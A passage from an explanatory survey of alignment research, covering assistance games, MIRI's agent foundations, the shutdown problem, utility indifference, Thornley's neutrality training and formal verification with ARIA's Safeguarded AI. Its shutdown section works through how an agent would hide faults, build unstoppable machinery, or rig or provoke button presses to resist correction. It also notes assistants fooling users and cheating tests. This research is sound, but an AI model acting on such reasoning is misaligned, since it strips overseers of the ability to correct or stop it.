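Sixteen people then each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in varying order. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. Several were impressed by how AssistanceZero learnt from corrections. When a player broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it would remove the others.

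These results are strong evidence against the claim that assistance games take too much computation for anything but toy problems, but weaker evidence that they beat RLHF. The researchers did not test full RLHF because raters would struggle to judge a single action, such as a step to the left. The imitation-trained assistant also learned from only a handful of expert sessions.

The experiment also shows that a fairly good model of people can be enough to help real players. But every goal was a house from a familiar collection and the scoring formula was correct, so the experiment could not test what happens when the formula is wrong, as in Carey's example, or when the person wants something the designers never considered. It also could not test whether the assistant would disable its off switch, because it had none.

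Two theoretical papers from 2026 also address the difficulty of solving assistance games. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of games in which the person can reveal the goal with a single well-chosen action, so the robot can work out the best strategy exactly. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient learning methods for repeated games in which the person acts once and the assistant responds.

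### Assistants that ask what you mean

Shallow Review's *Assistance games, assistive agents* still lists Russell and Dragan among the people working on the approach. Some recent work applies it to language models. Laidlaw and colleagues suggested treating each chat message as a move in the game. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would know the task and judge whether the assistant had completed it. An assistant that fooled the simulated user without completing the task would get a low score.

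Other researchers have built parts of this, though not always as assistance games. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), the assistant has to infer a simulated user's intention, which is taken from a real conversation. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that a small assistant improved after training with simulated users, and improved more when the simulated user supplied the reward than when a separate judge did. Doing without the judge saves computing power, but it may restore the assistant's incentive to fool the user.

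*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method that uses an assistance game to decide when an existing language model should ask a question. The model proposes several readings of a request and estimates how likely each is. REVOIR then simulates the user's answer to a possible question and calculates how much that answer would improve the result. The model asks only if the improvement over acting now outweighs the burden on the user.

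Suppose a user asks for a chart of last year's sales, and there is a 60% chance that they mean the financial year and a 40% chance that they mean the calendar year. The right chart is worth 1, and asking which year they mean reduces the value by 0.1. Asking is therefore worth 0.9 and guessing the financial year is worth 0.6, so the assistant should ask. But if the user can correct a wrong chart, and the correction also reduces the value by 0.1, guessing first is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, so the assistant should guess. A correction would come too late if the task were to send an email that couldn't be unsent.

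Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on simulated household tasks, such as making an omelette for someone who privately prefers non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. In a separate test with ambiguous questions, ordinary reasoning models generally asked for less clarification when given more time to think. They seem to have used the time to improve their answers instead of checking what the user meant.

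REVOIR plans only one step ahead, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have not yet tested it with real users. It performed well when its model of the user was inaccurate, but it estimates the value of a question from the interpretations it has already generated. If they all share the same mistake, it will estimate that asking has little value.

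## Agent foundations: the mathematics of idealised agents

A robot in an assistance game doesn't know what the person wants, but the theory assumes that it can calculate everything that follows from its beliefs and that it isn't part of the world it is trying to understand. Agent foundations drops these assumptions to work out mathematically what aligning a very capable agent would require.

Most of this work came from MIRI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the institute in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to reject this assumption, and the institute turned to alignment in about 2003. In 2013 it made mathematical research its main work. Its researchers wanted to understand reasoning, planning and self-modelling before anyone built a system that did all three well.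 They did not expect or want the first powerful AI to be an idealised agent.

### Agents that are part of the world

In the standard theory of rational choice, an agent assigns a probability to each way the world might be and takes the action whose results it calculates to be best on average. The theory runs into problems when the agent is itself a computer program.

An AI that is about to replace itself with an improved version can't check every decision the new version will make, because the new version is supposed to find better decisions than it could. It might instead reason that the new version acts only on what it can prove, and that whatever it proves is true. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, rules this out. If a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can already prove the statement. A system that could prove this about every statement could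 therefore prove anything, including that 1 = 2. The AI can approve a successor that uses weaker rules of proof, but then each generation would have weaker rules than the one before.

An agent that knows its own program also has trouble comparing its options. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an agent choosing between $5 and $10. In ordinary logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. So if the agent takes the $5, the statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true. An agent that searches for proofs about its own behaviour could prove this statement first and take the $5 because of it, which makes the statement true.

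An agent is smaller than the world that contains it, so it can't hold a complete model of that world. The usual guarantees for learning from evidence therefore don't apply, because they assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly right. According to MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed a framework called infra-Bayesianism for this situation.

### Logical induction

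MIRI's best-known result is about uncertainty in mathematics. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. Someone who has not calculated it might reasonably think there is a 10% chance that it is a 7. But probability theory requires that if A implies B, B is at least as likely as A. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, since a true statement follows from anything. A perfect reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before calculating it.

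Garrabrant and colleagues replaced this impossible standard with one based on a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probabilities set the prices, so a probability of 30% means anyone can buy or sell a share for 30 cents. A slow process publishes proofs one by one. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount. The rule covers only traders whose strategies a computer can work out fairly quickly.

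Many good habits of reasoning follow from this rule. For example, suppose the price of a statement kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever. A trader could repeatedly buy one share below 40 cents and sell it above 60, making at least 20 cents per round without ever risking more than 40. The trader's profits would have no limit, so a logical inductor's prices must eventually settle.

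Or suppose the price of a statement that cannot be disproved fell towards zero. A trader could buy one share at 50 cents or less, another at 25 or less, another at 12.5 or less, and so on. The shares would cost at most $1 in total, but the trader would own more and more of them, and each could still pay $1. The price therefore cannot approach zero.

If there is no quick way to predict a distant digit of π, a logical inductor learns to assign a probability of about 10% to each possible value. In the long run, its beliefs are consistent with one another. It also learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. Because this trust relies on probabilities instead of proofs, it avoids some of the problems caused by Löb's theorem.

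Garrabrant and colleagues showed that logical inductors are possible by finding a program that satisfies the rule. They called their solution "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The program uses computing power inefficiently, and the proofs describe what happens eventually, with only loose limits on how long that takes. The program doesn't choose actions, or even decide which questions are worth thinking about, so it leaves the $5 and $10 problem unsolved. The result is an advance on a question that statisticians and philosophers had discussed since at least 1950, but nobody can use it to make an AI system safer.

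### The shutdown problem

The shutdown problem is closer to engineering. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it will usually achieve less of that goal once it has stopped. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, add that an agent with the wrong goal has a reason to resist correction, even if it knows that its programmers meant to give it a different one, because the change would be a loss by the standard of its present goal.

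They doubted that two obvious remedies would work. If programmers penalised deception, the agent would still have a reason to look for ways to mislead them that fell outside their definition of deception. Making the agent uncertain about its goal, as in an assistance game, might not help if the programmers had designed it incorrectly, as Carey later showed. For example, an agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction might find out which drugs worked best and then resist attempts to stop it drugging everyone.

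Soares and colleagues reduced the problem to three steps. The agent takes an action, the programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent takes a final action. The programmers have written a normal goal, U_N, which may contain errors, and a shutdown goal, U_S, which rewards stopping safely. They want to combine these into a single goal with five properties:

1. The agent shuts down if somebody presses the button.
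2. It has no incentive to prevent this.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get somebody else to press it.
4. It builds helpers and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues U_N.

The simplest combination gives the agent its normal reward if nobody presses the button and a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose a robot's job is worth 10, and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. The robot could hide a fault, which would reduce that chance to 10%, or misbehave on purpose, which would raise it to 90%. Either action would lower the job's value to 9.

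| Reward for shutting down | Work openly | Hide the fault | Misbehave on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | **8.1** | 0.9 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

The agent works openly only if the reward for shutting down is close to what it would otherwise earn. Programmers might set this reward correctly at the start, but the correct amount changes with the agent's prospects. If the agent won the lottery, for example, it would have much more to lose by shutting down.

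Stuart Armstrong's technique of utility indifference adjusts the number automatically. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, an agent that has taken action a and is then shut down receives U_S plus a compensation payment:

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a].

The first term is the utility the agent expects if nobody presses the button. The second is the score it expects on the shutdown goal if somebody does. When the agent adds f(a) to U_S, the shutdown scores cancel out on average, so each action has the same expected utility whether or not anyone presses the button. The agent will therefore not give up even a little utility to change the chance of a press. It also shuts down when told to, because f(a) does not depend on its final action.

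However, the agent chooses its first action as if nobody would ever press the button. The table shows two choices where this goes wrong. In the first, an agent is writing software for heavy machinery, and adding a stop command takes slightly more work. The numbers for this choice are invented to illustrate the proof. In the second, from Soares and colleagues, the agent earns 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. It can watch the toss or build a small arm that presses the shutdown button on tails.

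| First action | Normal reward if nobody presses | Shutdown score if somebody presses | Compensation | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build machinery that obeys the button | 99 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| Build machinery that ignores it | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | **100** |
| Watch the coin | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Build the arm | 10 | 0 | 10 | **10** |

The agent builds machinery that nobody can stop. The programmers set a penalty of 1,000 for building it, but the compensation rises by the same amount and cancels the penalty. A penalty of a billion would be cancelled too, so the fourth property fails completely.

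The agent also builds the arm. Once the arm exists, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the agent's expected reward when nobody presses is 10. The compensation then makes shutdown worth 10 as well. This breaks the third property. By the same reasoning, an agent would remove a device that pressed the button on heads, which breaks the second. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might commit to doing damage whenever things went badly, so that somebody else would press the button.

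Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might solve the coin problem. They were less hopeful about the machinery, because the fourth and fifth properties conflict. An agent that pursues its normal goal exactly as if there were no button will not devote any resources to keeping its machinery stoppable. But if keeping it stoppable takes priority over everything else, the agent might spend all its time repeatedly checking that it could shut down.

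Even U_S is hard to write. If somebody presses the button while an agent is constructing a building, stopping all the machinery at once could injure people nearby, but taking the building down could keep parts of the agent running for days.

The paper left the problem open. Its proofs show that this form of utility indifference is not a full solution, but they do not rule out other designs.

### How MIRI moved on

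In early 2017, MIRI moved much of its effort to new research directions, most of which it kept private. The researchers were looking for a way to build AI whose reasoning people could follow, without relying on the training methods behind neural networks. Work on agent foundations continued on a smaller scale.

MIRI announced in December 2020 that the newer project had "largely failed". Nate Soares, who then ran the institute, wrote that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He was unsure whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the theory was flawed. He also said progress had been too slow given how soon powerful AI might arrive.

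MIRI staff had to clarify at the time that this was not a verdict on agent foundations. The same announcement praised two agent foundations projects, infra-Bayesianism and Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, as the institute's most interesting public work of the year. Cartesian frames is a theory of agents that doesn't assume a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings.

The institute changed its priorities again in 2023 and decided to concentrate on persuading governments to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI. Its leaders had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public and politicians had taken their warnings more seriously than they expected.

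In mid-2024, MIRI announced that its agent foundations team would leave at the end of June and continue as independent researchers. It said that Soares and Yudkowsky had grown more pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in the time available. MIRI praised the team's research and said it had considered changing the team's focus or sponsoring it as a separate group. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Abram Demski, one of those who left, wrote more bluntly that the team had been eliminated. He had been out of a job for over a month and asked readers to support his research through Patreon.

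Lack of time does not fully explain the decision. In a comment on the announcement, a reader asked why an organisation that wanted a pause in AI development would not pay for research that could use the extra time. A MIRI employee replied that the institute still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders did not have enough "aggregate hope" in agent foundations to keep supporting it. The leaders seem to have judged it less promising than their other options, even allowing for a possible pause. But they cited no result against the theory, and the employee still thought it better for the research to continue somewhere.

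A deadline is a practical obstacle, and whether it justified leaving agent foundations depends on when one expects artificial general intelligence (AGI). In late 2023, the median forecast among MIRI's researchers was that AGI would arrive in nine years. The case for dropping slow theoretical work is stronger for someone who expects AGI sooner, unless other AI systems can speed that work up, and weaker for someone who expects governments to delay AGI.

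### Arguments for and against returning

Supporters of agent foundations argue that theory can find problems before experiments do. Researchers described how strong optimisation would exploit a faulty measure before AI systems routinely cheated on tests. MIRI's work on this subject included quantilizers. Supporters also say that some problems do not depend on how an AI works. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, whether it runs on written rules or a neural network. Finally, they argue that this research carries little risk because it is unlikely to help anyone build a more powerful AI.

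Critics say that hardly any results from agent foundations have reached real systems. In online discussions, several have asked for examples in which the mathematics itself made a difference, rather than the informal ideas that came with it. This request is fair, since people don't need a theorem to understand that an AI might cheat on a test, and engineers don't use logical inductors. Critics also worry that the theory describes agents with perfectly consistent goals, which language models may never have. Supporters say they study idealised agents mostly because the mathematics of more realistic ones is still too hard.

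Work from the past few years is a better test than these general arguments, because some of it was meant to produce something people could train or measure.

### An agent that doesn't care how long it runs

The philosopher Elliott Thornley examined which assumptions cause the shutdown problem. He proved that an agent that satisfies standard conditions of rational choice, and cares enough about outcomes to be useful, will often have a reason to press its shutdown button or prevent others from pressing it. The more patient the agent is, the more it will sacrifice to do so.

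One of the conditions is that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. A slight improvement to either option ends exact indifference, so someone exactly indifferent between a job in Lisbon and a job in Oslo would choose Oslo if it paid one euro more. Most people who couldn't decide between the two jobs would still be undecided after that change, because they neither prefer one job nor are exactly indifferent.

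Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Suppose an agent will be shut down at either noon or midnight. It prefers 4 coins to 3 if it stops at noon, and 10 to 9 if it stops at midnight, but it has no preference between 4 coins by noon and 10 by midnight. Thornley proved that, under some further conditions, such an agent would ignore how likely each stopping time was and judge an action only by how well it did at each one.

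Suppose the two stopping times are equally likely, and the agent can spend one coin to block the button, which raises the chance of running until midnight to 90%.

| | Coins if it stops at noon | Coins if it stops at midnight | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| Block the button | 3 | 9 | 8.4 |

An ordinary agent compares the averages and blocks the button. Thornley's agent would be one coin worse off at either stopping time if it blocked the button, so it leaves the button alone. This reasoning requires that resisting shutdown always has some downside for the agent. Thornley argues that it would, since resistance uses up time or resources.

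The proposal does better than utility indifference in the machinery example. No compensation cancels the penalty, so an agent that builds machinery ignoring the button gains 1 if it keeps running and loses 1,000 if it is shut down. The agent will therefore build machinery that people can stop, provided its designers remembered to include the penalty and the agent gives reasonable weight to being shut down.

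The coin toss is less reassuring. Suppose an agent that is shut down early scores 0 whatever happens. Building the arm raises its average reward from 5 to 10 if it keeps running and leaves its reward at 0 if it is shut down early. If the agent considers only the average reward for each running time, it should build the arm, unless its designers penalise that separately.

### Training for neutrality

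In 2024, Thornley and four colleagues tested a way to train such agents in small gridworlds. An agent collected coins for a fixed number of steps, but it could press a button to delay the end of the episode. It played many episodes in a row and received the reward

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

- c is the value of the coins it collected, and m is the most it could have collected in an episode of that length.
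- i is the number of the current episode in the series.
- n is how many times it has already chosen this length.
- k is the number of possible lengths.
- λ is a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen a short episode three times and a long one once. If it chooses a short one again, its reward is multiplied by 0.9^(3 − 2) = 0.9. If it chooses a long one, its reward is multiplied by 0.9^(1 − 2), or about 1.11. The agent does best by choosing each length about equally often and collecting as many coins as it can whichever it chooses.

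The agents learnt to choose between the lengths almost at random while still collecting coins efficiently, whereas ordinary agents nearly always chose the length that offered more coins. Training took little longer than usual. Later experiments applied the same reward to neural networks and language models, which kept the behaviour in situations that were not in their training.

This is a good answer to the critics' request, because the theorems showed which condition to give up, and giving it up led to a reward formula that researchers could test. The experiments are less informative about safety, because they show only that training can make an agent choose at random between short and long episodes when offered the choice. They do not show that a capable agent would leave its off switch alone during a long task if it had learnt other goals elsewhere in training and had to work out for itself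 that blocking the switch would help.

### Putting the button first

Nayebi (2026) starts from the same five properties but instead gives the agent separate scores for obeying people, keeping the switch within their reach, being honest, having low impact and doing its task, in that order of priority. Earlier scores always outweigh later ones, so no amount of useful work can justify disabling the switch. Nayebi proves that such an agent satisfies the safety properties in a version of the off-switch game, and that the chance of a violation stays limited if the scores contain small errors.

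Ranking the goals so that safety always comes first settles the conflict between keeping the agent stoppable and getting work done. It also makes the old worry about endless checking more serious, since the agent could give up any amount of useful work for a slightly better chance that the off switch works. The design needs scores that correctly measure obedience and honesty, and nobody knows how to write these for an agent working in the real world. Nayebi proves that no general method can decide whether a tampered-with agent will ever violate the safety properties, so engineers could check such an agent only over a limited period.

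### World models and shared concepts

Some recent results do not depend on how an agent works inside. Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in 2025 that any agent good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must contain a model of its world, even if nobody built one into it. Their proof includes a way to extract the model from the agent's choices.

Suppose a researcher wants to know what the agent believes about the chance that a certain door opens when it pushes. The researcher offers it two ways to succeed at a task of 50 pushes. In one, the door must open at most 20 times, and in the other, more than 20 times. The agent's first move reveals which it is aiming for, and so which it considers more likely. By changing the number 20 and asking again, the researcher can work out the probability. The error in this estimate is at most

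√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where P is the true probability, n is the number of steps in the hardest goals the agent can handle, and δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible success rate. For a perfect agent with goals of 51 steps and a true probability of 50%, the error is at most 10 percentage points. With 5,001 steps, it is at most one.

Under the theorem's assumptions, a very capable agent that plans ahead must have a detailed model of the world, contrary to the hope that it might do without one. An agent that cares only about its next step needs no such model. The assumptions are strict, since they require a world with a finite number of states and unchanging rules, and an agent that can see everything. The theorem is also of little use for rare events. If the true probability is 0.1%, the error for 51-step goals can be as large as 0.6 percentage points, which is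 too large to show whether an agent understands an unlikely disaster.

It also doesn't show that people could understand the model they extracted. John Wentworth and David Lorell (2025) worked on that question with a theory of what they call natural latents. Suppose a bent coin lands heads 70% of the time, and you record a thousand tosses. You could estimate this bias fairly accurately from either the first 500 tosses or the last 500. Once you know the bias, seeing one half doesn't help you predict the other. These two properties make the bias a natural latent.

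Wentworth and Lorell proved that such a quantity carries over from one model to another. If a second model makes the same predictions and has its own explanation for why the two halves are alike, you can calculate the bias from that explanation, whatever form it takes. The result holds approximately if the conditions hold approximately. People and an AI might therefore share some concepts even if the AI learnt them in its own way, which would make it easier to find out what the AI believes.

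The theorem does not show where in a neural network to find the shared concept. It also assumes that both models make the same predictions, and an AI much better than people at predicting the world would not meet this condition. The theorem may not apply to the concepts that matter most for safety. You can estimate a coin's bias from any large sample of tosses, but it is much less clear that you could work out what counts as harm or consent from separate parts of the world in the same way.

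## Formal proof as a safety guarantee

Formal verification proves things about particular programs, whereas most theorems in agent foundations are about idealised agents. Somebody writes down exactly what a program must do in a machine-readable language, and a proof checker confirms every step of a proof that the program does it. Engineers have long used the method on computer chips and critical software. Some AI safety researchers hoped to use it on AI, but it took a lot of expert labour and seemed a poor fit for neural networks. AI can now do much of that labour, which is the main reason to re-examine the idea.

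### What a proof covers

Suppose a cash machine runs this program when a customer asks to withdraw money:

```
if amount ≤ balance:
    balance = balance − amount
```

The bank wants to be sure that nobody can overdraw an account. The specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, is that if a balance is at least 0 before the program runs, it will still be at least 0 afterwards.

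The proof has two cases. If the amount is no more than the balance, subtracting it leaves at least 0. If the amount is more than the balance, the program does nothing, so the balance doesn't change. Every possible request falls into one of these cases, so the proof also covers requests that a tester never tried, even if the tester tried a million others.

But a customer who asks to withdraw −50 gains 50, and the program still meets its specification. A program that ignored every request would also meet it. The bank could add that the amount must be positive and state what the new balance should be, but somebody has to notice the gap first. The proof also doesn't cover whether the machine hands out the right notes or whether its memory chips work.

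Proofs about longer programs are much harder to write. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) says that engineers verify only a tiny fraction of all software because verification takes far more human labour than programming.

### Why neural networks seemed out of reach

A programmer writes each line of a cash machine's software for a reason, and a proof can follow those reasons. A neural network is a huge set of numbers that come from training rather than from a programmer's individual choices. Specifying what the network should do is also hard, since no formula defines a picture of a cat. Researchers therefore often verify something narrower, such as that no small change to one particular picture will change the network's answer.

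A network with two neurons shows how this works. The input, x, is between −1 and 1. The first neuron outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The second outputs −x if x is negative and 0 otherwise. The network adds the two outputs, and we want to prove that the total never exceeds 1.

The quickest method is to add the highest output of each neuron, which is 1, but this shows only that the total is at most 2. We can get a tighter limit by splitting the problem into two cases. The second neuron outputs 0 when x is positive or zero, and the first outputs 0 when x is negative, so the total is at most 1 in both cases. Each further neuron that needs a split can double the number of cases, and 100 of them could produce about 10³⁰. The best tools calculate tighter limits first so that they need fewer splits.

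Researchers compare neural network verification tools in a yearly competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call neural network verification "an open problem". Eleven teams entered, up from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The test problems included image classifiers and networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, and each set of problems had a total time limit of six hours. Most tools ran on a machine whose graphics processor had 24 gigabytes of memory. That is enough to store about six billion 32-bit numbers before any calculation starts, far fewer than the 175 billion parameters of GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

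Even these proofs describe a slightly simplified network, because many tools assume exact arithmetic, while real computers round. The competition's earlier rules tolerated small numerical errors, so one tool could prove that a property held while another got credit for a counterexample to it. The organisers tightened the rules in 2026, but Ladner and colleagues say that the way a computer rounds can still change the result in very close cases.

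Language models are much larger than these networks, and the properties people care about are much vaguer. Proving that a chatbot will never help a terrorist is far harder than proving that a small change to an image won't alter its label.

### Tegmark and Omohundro's plan

In 2023, Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro proposed a way round the problem. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, expect that the powerful systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks at all. Their plan has five steps:

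1. A neural network learns to do a task.
2. AI turns what the network has learnt into ordinary code.
3. People, with help from AI, specify what the code must and must not do.
4. AI proves that the code meets the specification.
5. The hardware checks the proof and refuses to run any code without one.

Proponents of formal proof argue that neural networks are powerful because they are good at learning, and that once a network has found an algorithm, ordinary code could run it just as well. The result would resemble the readable programs of older symbolic AI, but the algorithms would be found through machine learning.

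In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a toy example in which an automatic method extracted the algorithm a small network had learnt for adding numbers and rewrote it as Python code. His group then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. The proof covers the Python code but doesn't establish whether the network always gives the same answers. Nobody has converted a whole language model into code this way. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an AI might need human-level general intelligence to turn everything it knows into code, and they note that some researchers think it would be too late by then.

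The best part of the argument for formal proof is that proofs are hard to find but easy to check. Suppose a proof has 40 steps with two choices at each, which makes about a trillion candidates. If an AI can split it into two separate 20-step proofs, there are about two million. A short program can check the finished proof in both cases. The checker for Metamath, a language for mathematical proofs, takes 300 lines of Python. People therefore don't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof, so even a badly aligned AI could supply useful proofs.

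Tegmark and Omohundro claim that formally proving that systems are safe is the only path to controllable AGI. They argue that a computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find that way. This argument is reasonable for a fixed mathematical description of a computer. But a proof that exists might be far too long for anyone to find, and an attacker might exploit something the description leaves out.

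### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Tegmark, Omohundro, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, set out a broader framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a dangerous system. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, for example, but users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. The paper compares this with bridge building in the 1870s, when about a quarter of new bridges fell down within ten years. Better engineering theory later cut the rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

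The framework can leave the neural network unchanged and check its proposed actions. Each of the framework's three components can be weak or strong.

| Component | What it provides | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A prediction of what could happen if the AI acts | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model of causes and effects that experts have fully audited |
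| Specification | A definition of acceptable results | Instructions in everyday language that another AI interprets | A formal statement that people have checked |
| Verifier | Evidence that the action meets the specification | A few improvised tests | A proof, or a proven limit on the probability of failure |

Suppose an AI manages a town's electricity, and the cable into the town can carry 10 megawatts. The AI proposes to charge 500 electric cars at midnight, each drawing 7 kilowatts, for a total of 3.5 megawatts.

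The world model describes the cable, the chargers and the town's other electricity use. Nobody can predict household use exactly, so the model gives a range of 4 to 6 megawatts for other use at midnight. The specification requires that the load on the cable never exceed 10 megawatts. The verifier has to prove that the plan meets this limit for every level of use in the range. The highest possible total is 6 + 3.5 = 9.5 megawatts, so the verifier approves the plan and issues a certificate that others can check.

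If the AI proposes to charge 700 cars, the total could reach 10.9 megawatts. The verifier can't prove that the plan is safe, so a simpler backup system keeps the existing schedule. The plan might have worked, because other use might have been only 4 megawatts, but the framework rejects any plan that can't be proven safe. Dalrymple and colleagues also want software to keep comparing the world model's predictions with what happens and to switch to the backup if the two differ.

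The AI that proposed the plan could be a neural network that nobody understands, because the safety argument depends on the three components. Scientist AI's guardrail similarly depends on its predictor and a definition of harm.

### A proof about a model

If a cold night raises the town's other electricity use to 7 megawatts, the same plan overloads the cable even though the proof is correct. Critics of guaranteed safe AI cite this gap between the model and the world more often than any other.

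*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) points out that formal verification draws conclusions from complete sets of rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set. Its example is the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used formal methods to rule out errors in the computer's design, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. A defective transistor or an unexpected gust could still have ended the mission.

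An older objection, which *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, is that a safety proof might lose its relevance the next time physicists revise their theories. This is one of the weaker objections. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that present theories seem to be completely accurate in many ordinary settings, and that a specification could require the AI to stay within those settings. They accept that even perfect physics wouldn't be enough. For example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that somebody has to measure.

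The gap looks widest in biology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, among other applications, an AI that checks DNA orders and verifies that the risk of harmful use is below a strict limit. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the AI safety researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds compared such proposals to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dickson mentions a leading 2022 simulation that covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. A human body has trillions of cells, and a virus can take years to do its damage.

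Society is also hard to model. Proving that a chatbot's answer won't mislead anyone would require knowing who might read it, where they might repost it and what other people already believe.

Harm is also hard to define. A genuine photograph can mislead people when it is shown out of context, and people disagree about whether some things are harmful. Any measurable substitute for harm is subject to Goodhart's law, so Dalrymple and colleagues say a specification for a strong optimiser may have to be very accurate.

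### Probabilities and narrow problems

Defenders reply that a guarantee need not be absolute. If the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, an action plan that is safe according to the model will be safe in reality for n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

In the electricity example, if other use falls outside the expected range on one night in 1,000, a plan with a proof still has at least a 99.9% chance of being safe on any one night. Over a year, the guarantee falls to 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 69%. To guarantee 99% for a year, the model could fail no more than about once in 36,000 nights, or once a century. No electricity company has records that could confirm this directly for a modern town full of electric cars. The formula is useful for working out how good the model has to be, but it doesn't provide a way to find ε.

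Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated plans to take control, accurate world models must be possible. This seems too optimistic, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, perhaps after several attempts, while a safety model must cover everything the AI might do. The attacker's model might also be inside a neural network where nobody can inspect it.

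The more persuasive reply from proponents of formal proof is to start with narrow problems. They suggest computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, AI chips that work only in certain places, and DNA synthesisers that cannot make particular pathogens. A synthesiser can compare an order with a list of forbidden sequences without simulating a human body. It would still make a dangerous sequence missing from the list, but it would reliably block those on it.

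A narrow property may also be easier to state for a whole system than for each part. For example, engineers can specify that a car must not hit anyone, even though nobody can write a formula that picks out every pedestrian in a camera image. To prove that the car meets this specification, they still need a model of how often the camera fails.

Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't think it replaces other work on AI safety. He also thinks a plan to build such software instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. Tool AI has the same problem.

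### ARIA changes course

The largest attempt to put the framework into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme funded by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research. David Dalrymple, known as davidad, designed and directed it. Work began in mid-2024 and should finish at the end of 2027.

The main idea was a "gatekeeper", a system that would let a powerful AI act only when it could supply a mathematical guarantee. The table lists the programme's three original parts and what happened to each.

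| Original part | Original plan | What ARIA did later |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Build mathematical languages and software for world models, specifications and proofs | Expanded it and renamed it "Tooling" |
| Machine learning | Give £18 million to a non-profit to develop AI that could use these tools | Cancelled it and moved the money to Tooling |
| Applications | Try the gatekeeper in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications | Let the first projects finish, cancelled their second phase and turned to cybersecurity |

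Nine teams won places in the first phase of the applications part, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One Oxford team planned to use AI to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries. The team said grid operators had avoided the most promising method because it had no safety guarantees.

ARIA stopped the machine-learning part in November 2025, shortly before applications for the £18 million closed. Dalrymple explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he thought that companies would soon produce most of the abilities he had planned to fund. He told colleagues that he would probably reject all the applicants, and ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping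 that part immediately.

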